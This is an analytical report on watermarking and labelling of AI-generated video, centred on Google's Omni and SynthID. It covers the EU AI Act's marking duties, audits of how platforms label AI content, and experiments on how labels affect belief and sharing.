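Article 50(2) exempts AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the material or its meaning. EBU Spotlight's summary that the EU now requires a label on all AI-generated or modified content is therefore too broad. Using AI to brighten a shot of the dry square would probably be exempt, but using it to add a flood would not.

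This exemption fits badly with SynthID because it depends on whether an edit changes the meaning, while the watermark's strength depends on how many pixels the edit changes. For a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, such as the new words on the protester's banner, signed metadata could be the only mark that meets the legal requirement.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. For satire and art, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The duty applies to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. An advertising agency that publishes the flood clip would therefore have to disclose the AI, but a man who sends it to his friends as a joke would not, even if one of them forwards it widely.

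Neither paragraph requires platforms to preserve the marks in uploaded files, so the clip could reach the group chat without its metadata even if Google complied with its duty.

The Act explicitly applies Article 50 to free and open-source AI, though it exempts much of that AI from its other rules. A company that publishes an open video generator in the EU therefore has to provide for marking. The law can do much less about a hobbyist who deletes the watermarking code at home, or an anonymous developer who uploads a modified version from outside Europe.

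### How long companies had to comply

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 should have until 2 February 2027 to meet the marking duty. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled on an earlier deadline, 2 December 2026.

The first Omni Flash came out in May, early enough to qualify for the extra time. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out after 2 August, and a regulator might reasonably treat them as new systems if the model had changed substantially. That would make no practical difference for the watermark, because Google marked Omni videos from the first day, but it could matter for any version that lacks a second mark.

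The law's effect is easier to see with text. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU on 5 October, saying it did so to comply with the Act. Simons noted that Anthropic had recently announced watermarks for text from its Claude models. Google had used SynthID on images for three years before the duty began, so the Act can't be the reason Omni videos carry it. The Act does make the watermark harder for Google to drop.

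### The code Google signed

The Act sets the goal but doesn't specify which technology to use. The Commission therefore organised a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Massin (2026) announced Google's signature on 24 July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. OpenAI also refers to its commitments under the code.

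The March 2026 draft of the code required two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and made fingerprinting or logging optional.

Omni videos from the Gemini app, Flow, YouTube and Google Cloud's business platform appear to carry both marks and so to meet the requirement. It is less clear whether videos from the Gemini API do, because a clip with SynthID alone would have only one layer. Developers who sell videos in the EU have good reason to check. OpenAI has a similar gap, as its August table lists both marks for images but only SynthID for audio.

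Two layers of marking on a file when it leaves Google also don't show that the marking meets the Act's robustness requirement. Google hasn't published detection rates for video, but a regulator could ask for them.

Drafts of the code also called for companies to give the public a free way to check for their marks. This may be partly why Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone in October, five months after Kohli said the company no longer planned to.

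Massin supported transparency but worried that adding regulation while the technology is still changing could hurt Europe's competitiveness. She also argued that flooding content with "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" could confuse people. That is a fair objection to putting several notices on one video, but a much weaker one to machine-readable marks, which people can't see without software. A platform could read all of the marks and show one clear label.

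Massin presented SynthID as a way to spread "interoperable watermarking tools". It is interoperable in that several companies can use it and one website can read most of their marks. But Google controls the image and video decoder, its Gemini app ignored its partners' watermarks in October, and Meta and ByteDance use other systems. If regulators want a single check to work across companies, they will have to push for shared access to decoders as well as more watermarks.

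## How observers judged the measures

Journalists who covered Google's May expansion mostly welcomed it but doubted it would achieve much while platforms hid the marks and many generators added none. Few of them discussed Omni itself. Most comments from media-forensics and human rights specialists predate the model and concern AI labels in general.

### Wider access to checks

Weatherbed (2026), in *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*, welcomed the expansion as the kind of collaboration she had been waiting for. Because Chrome dominates the browser market, far more people would come across the check. They would no longer have to try Gemini and then a separate C2PA site for a file that might carry either mark or neither. A check in the browser could also partly make up for websites that ignore the marks.

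She considers SynthID sturdier than Content Credentials because it is harder to strip out. She rarely sees C2PA metadata expose a fake, but recalled several cases in which fact-checkers had cited SynthID. This is one journalist's recollection, but a later case supports it. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to trace a fake photo of the UK home secretary to OpenAI's tools. Tracing the photo depended on Google's new partnership with OpenAI as well as on the watermark.

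NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested Gemini on five images from Google's image generator after removing their visible marks. Gemini recognised all five as AI-made. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that missed 30% of such images would still recognise all five about one time in six.

Indicator thought the expansion would help investigators and the public, but pointed out that it came after synthetic media had already flooded the internet.

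Professional fact-checkers gained less from the expansion than the public did, because they could already use Gemini and had other methods. In April 2026, before Omni's release, Full Fact found SynthID in an election candidate's AI videos, and also noticed buses that blended into each other and shops with gibberish signs. The watermark will matter more as generators stop making such mistakes.

### Has SynthID exposed a deceptive Omni video?

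No published fact-check appears to name Omni as the source of a deceptive video. The candidate's videos predate Omni, and the fake McConnell picture was a still image. Full Fact found a SynthID watermark in another fake video but did not name the model that made it.

People may still have used Omni to deceive others. The SynthID Detector shows which company's AI made a file but not which model, so a fact-checker who found the watermark in the flood clip couldn't tell whether it came from Omni or Veo. Fakes that lost their watermark would be even less likely to appear in a count of Omni cases. If the payload identifies the model, Google could publish how many of the videos people check come from Omni, although that wouldn't show how many were deceptive.

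### Google's two roles

Weatherbed's main reservation was that Google had made itself "both the supplier and the solution", promoting transparency while developing the technology that people use to mislead others. She could forgive this if SynthID made a noticeable difference, but she was not hopeful, given the scale of the problem. TechSpective (2026) was more favorable, calling the expansion of the two marks perhaps Google's most socially responsible announcement at I/O.

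A good reply to Weatherbed is that only Google can mark every Omni clip before the user gets it. A company that released the same generator and left the remedy to others would deserve more criticism.

Google still has a conflict of interest. It profits from more convincing video, while viewers bear the consequences of being fooled, such as moving a car because of a fake flood video. Google also decides how well its safeguards have to work and how much outsiders learn about them. It has published no detection rates for video, and it made the visible mark optional after users complained.

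Google's record before Omni was mixed. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, which should be the easiest for them to recognise. In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator found that Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That seems too harsh, because four of the five platforms had improved since October. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, drew a more useful lesson from the first audit. She said researchers and regulators should keep testing these systems and not assume a feature works because a company has launched it.

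### The burden on viewers

A check in Chrome helps only people who suspect a video enough to use it. *Is It Real, or Is It AI?*, a general 2025 article about watermarking in Communications of the ACM, argues that patchy watermarking and labelling leave the burden on users. Mike Perkins, who studies synthetic content at British University Vietnam, told the magazine that the flaws in fakes were becoming so small that society would have to rely on viewers' critical thinking. He recommended more education about what AI can do.

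Education has limits, as Johnson's spaghetti clip showed, and fakes can spread faster than warnings. The Star (2025) cites a NewsGuard finding that more than 3 million people watched one unlabelled AI video within days.

People also use the verification tools far less often than they watch videos. In March, people watched Shorts 200 billion times a day. In October, Google's tools handled about a million checks a day, or about one for every 200,000 of those views. The comparison is crude, since most Shorts need no check and many checks are of pictures from elsewhere, but checking seems unlikely to become a routine part of scrolling.

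Not everyone has to check, however. One person in the group chat could test the flood clip and tell the others, and a single Snopes article about the McConnell picture could reach thousands of people. This works best for fakes that circulate publicly for days, because fact-checkers may never see a clip sent in a private chat during a storm, and neighbours may act on it within minutes.

Even people who check can get misleading answers. Novak (2026) describes giving Gemini an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*. Gemini correctly identified the picture as artificial, but its answer also stated that someone had merely added Grimace to a genuine photo from March 2024, which Novak could not find.

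People could also come to rely too much on checking whether content is AI-generated. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so more than three-quarters of its work concerns something else. Checking only for AI would not catch, for example, six-year-old flood footage with a new caption.

### Do platforms show the marks?

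Platforms could do much of this work by reading the marks and labelling the videos, but several tests from before Omni suggest that they often didn't.

In a small 2025 test described in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video on eight platforms. Indicator's two audits used far more material. In 2025, AI Forensics instead examined what people find when they search TikTok and Instagram.

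| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One AI video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed it, in the expanded description; no platform kept the Content Credentials |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 labelled, or 33% |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI imagery in search results | About half labelled on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
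| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |

Indicator's audits are the strongest evidence because Indicator made the material itself and knew that every item should be labeled. AI Forensics better reflects what users encounter, but it found only 13 AI posts in Instagram's top results, so its 23% figure represents three posts.

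In the March audit, failures depended on how Indicator had made the item, which platform it used and even which device it uploaded from. Meta apparently added no Content Credentials to media from its meta.ai site. It used a different metadata field, according to IPTC. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, viewers learn nothing from the data.

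These audits predate Omni, OpenAI's adoption of SynthID and YouTube's automatic labels, so they can't show how well platforms label Omni clips today. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit since. YouTube's result of about 50% is the nearest thing to a baseline for a clip made in Flow and uploaded as a Short.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. A better defence for platforms is that wrong labels hurt people. Meta changed its "Made by AI" tag to "AI Info" after photographers complained about labels on work they had edited in Photoshop, The Verge reported. This is a good reason to say more precisely what AI did to a picture, but not to hide the information altogether.

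Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. Creators who depend on recommendations will have a strong reason to disclose. But Instagram can act only when it detects that a label is missing, and it had the worst result of the five platforms in March. It admits that its systems may make mistakes and lets creators request a review. Mistakes will also do more harm than before, because a photographer whose picture is wrongly flagged could lose her audience as well as getting an unwanted tag.

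### What labels change when people see them

*Labeling AI-generated media online* gives some of the clearest estimates of what a visible label does. It reports two experiments in which participants saw posts with AI-generated images, either with or without a label. The table shows how much the labels changed their answers in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

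| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post's main claims | −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.12) | −0.25 (−0.33 to −0.17) |
| Willingness to share | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| Willingness to "like" | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.08) | −0.09 (−0.17 to −0.001) |
| Willingness to look for more information | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.02) | −0.08 (−0.17 to −0.003) |
| Willingness to comment or reply | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.02) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |

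These effects are modest. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw a label in the second experiment believed the post about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of the group without labels. Labels affected sharing less than belief, and sharing was measured only by what participants said they would do. Labels also made participants slightly less interested in finding out more. A viewer who sees an AI label on the flood clip may therefore be no more likely to open the original Short and learn that the square is real.

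There is less evidence about video. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* describes an experiment with AI videos that varied the label and the video's quality. Labels made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or willingness to share.

Studies of text found even weaker effects on behaviour. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some saw a label saying an AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used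 a representative sample of UK adults, found that a label made a text seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

The difference between text and images makes sense, because a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a clip of a river flooding matters only if the river flooded. Labels should therefore be more effective against fake footage than against an AI-made campaign advert that isn't presented as a recording.

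The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research comparing labels that described how content was made with labels that warned it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. YouTube uses a plain label. A warning might do more to slow the flood clip's spread, but YouTube would first have to judge that the clip was misleading. A watermark can't show that.

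The review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect, which makes unlabelled posts seem more credible, persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment with AI labels that had a similar result. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

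This makes patchy labelling worse than the experiments alone suggest. If a platform labelled only half of its AI posts, belief would fall by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations across all of its AI posts, even if everyone noticed the labels. If people also found the unlabelled half more credible, the average drop would be even smaller.

### Harm that disclosure does not undo

AI videos can cause harm without deceiving anyone. If YouTube labelled the baker's flood clip and every viewer noticed the label, she would still appear in a video she never agreed to. Many creators objected to appearing in videos without their consent when YouTube opened their Shorts to remixing. A label would also do little for a family grieving someone whose death is mocked in an AI video. In January 2026, Indicator described such videos, including ones of Renée Good, as "technology-facilitated dehumanization".

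Marking AI content also has limits against sexual deepfakes. In its May newsletter, Indicator pointed to a 404 Media report about a Pennsylvania student who used AI to make explicit images of four ninth-grade classmates. The pictures would humiliate the girls even if everyone at school knew they were fake. Google bans such content from Omni, and nothing suggests that a Google tool made these images.

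TechSpective argues that if Taylor Swift, a billionaire with lawyers and publicists, could suffer so badly from fake images, an ordinary person has almost no chance against targeted harassment. It then presents SynthID and Content Credentials as protection. The concern about harassment is sound, but the marks are a poor answer to it because they don't take anything down.

Marks can still help victims. Someone whose employer has seen a fake video of her stealing could use a SynthID result to show that AI was involved and to identify which company to complain to. A label could also reduce the harm from people believing the video, though the experiments suggest that much of that belief would remain.

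Removing explicit deepfakes addresses the problem more directly than verification does, and it doesn't require viewers to check anything. Indicator reviewed how 16 companies handle removal requests under new US rules on nonconsensual deepfake nudes, and found that the procedures varied widely and weren't always easy to find. Ofcom, the British regulator, recommended that platforms find explicit deepfakes through hash matching, which compares new uploads with codes calculated from known images. A victim then doesn't have to find and report every copy.

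### Doubt about genuine footage

Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Indicator in 2025 that the problem went beyond individual deepfakes to "the erosion of trust in visual truth itself". He was talking about AI labelling in general, months before Omni. In March, Indicator listed problems that labelling known AI content would not solve, including people dismissing real images as synthetic.

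More checking could make this worse because SynthID can't prove that footage is genuine. If an official dismisses a resident's real flood video as AI, a negative result won't settle the argument. A false positive, like those Full Fact may have found in politicians' images, would weaken her position further. Contradictory answers, like the three Gemini gave The Intercept (2026) about one White House picture, also let people who want to dismiss something quote whichever answer suits them.

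AI classifiers are a greater risk to genuine footage than SynthID is. NewsGuard (2026) investigated cases in which general-purpose detectors flagged real news images as AI. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur could cause such errors. He added that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Such detectors are therefore especially likely to wrongly flag war footage, which governments and armed groups have strong reasons to deny. Most viewers who hear that an AI detector identified footage as fake won't know whether it used a classifier or a watermark.

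People dismissed awkward real footage as fake long before they had AI detectors, and there is little direct evidence that access to a checker makes them do so more often. Novak and iMagazine both worry about the opposite mistake, in which a missing watermark makes a fake seem real. When Novak uploaded a picture from Grok, however, the SynthID Detector rated it "unlikely" to come from a SynthID partner's AI and displayed a warning that another organisation's tool could have made it. OpenAI says its own checker gives no definitive conclusion when it finds no mark.

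Signed camera footage would give the resident positive evidence that her video is genuine. For that reason, Weatherbed considered Meta's plan to label camera-captured media on Instagram a real test for C2PA. She connected the plan with a prediction by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that people will have to stop "assuming what we see is real by default". That change would help a resident who films the flood on a recent Pixel, but it could hurt her neighbour with an older phone, whose equally genuine video would have no label and might look suspicious beside hers.
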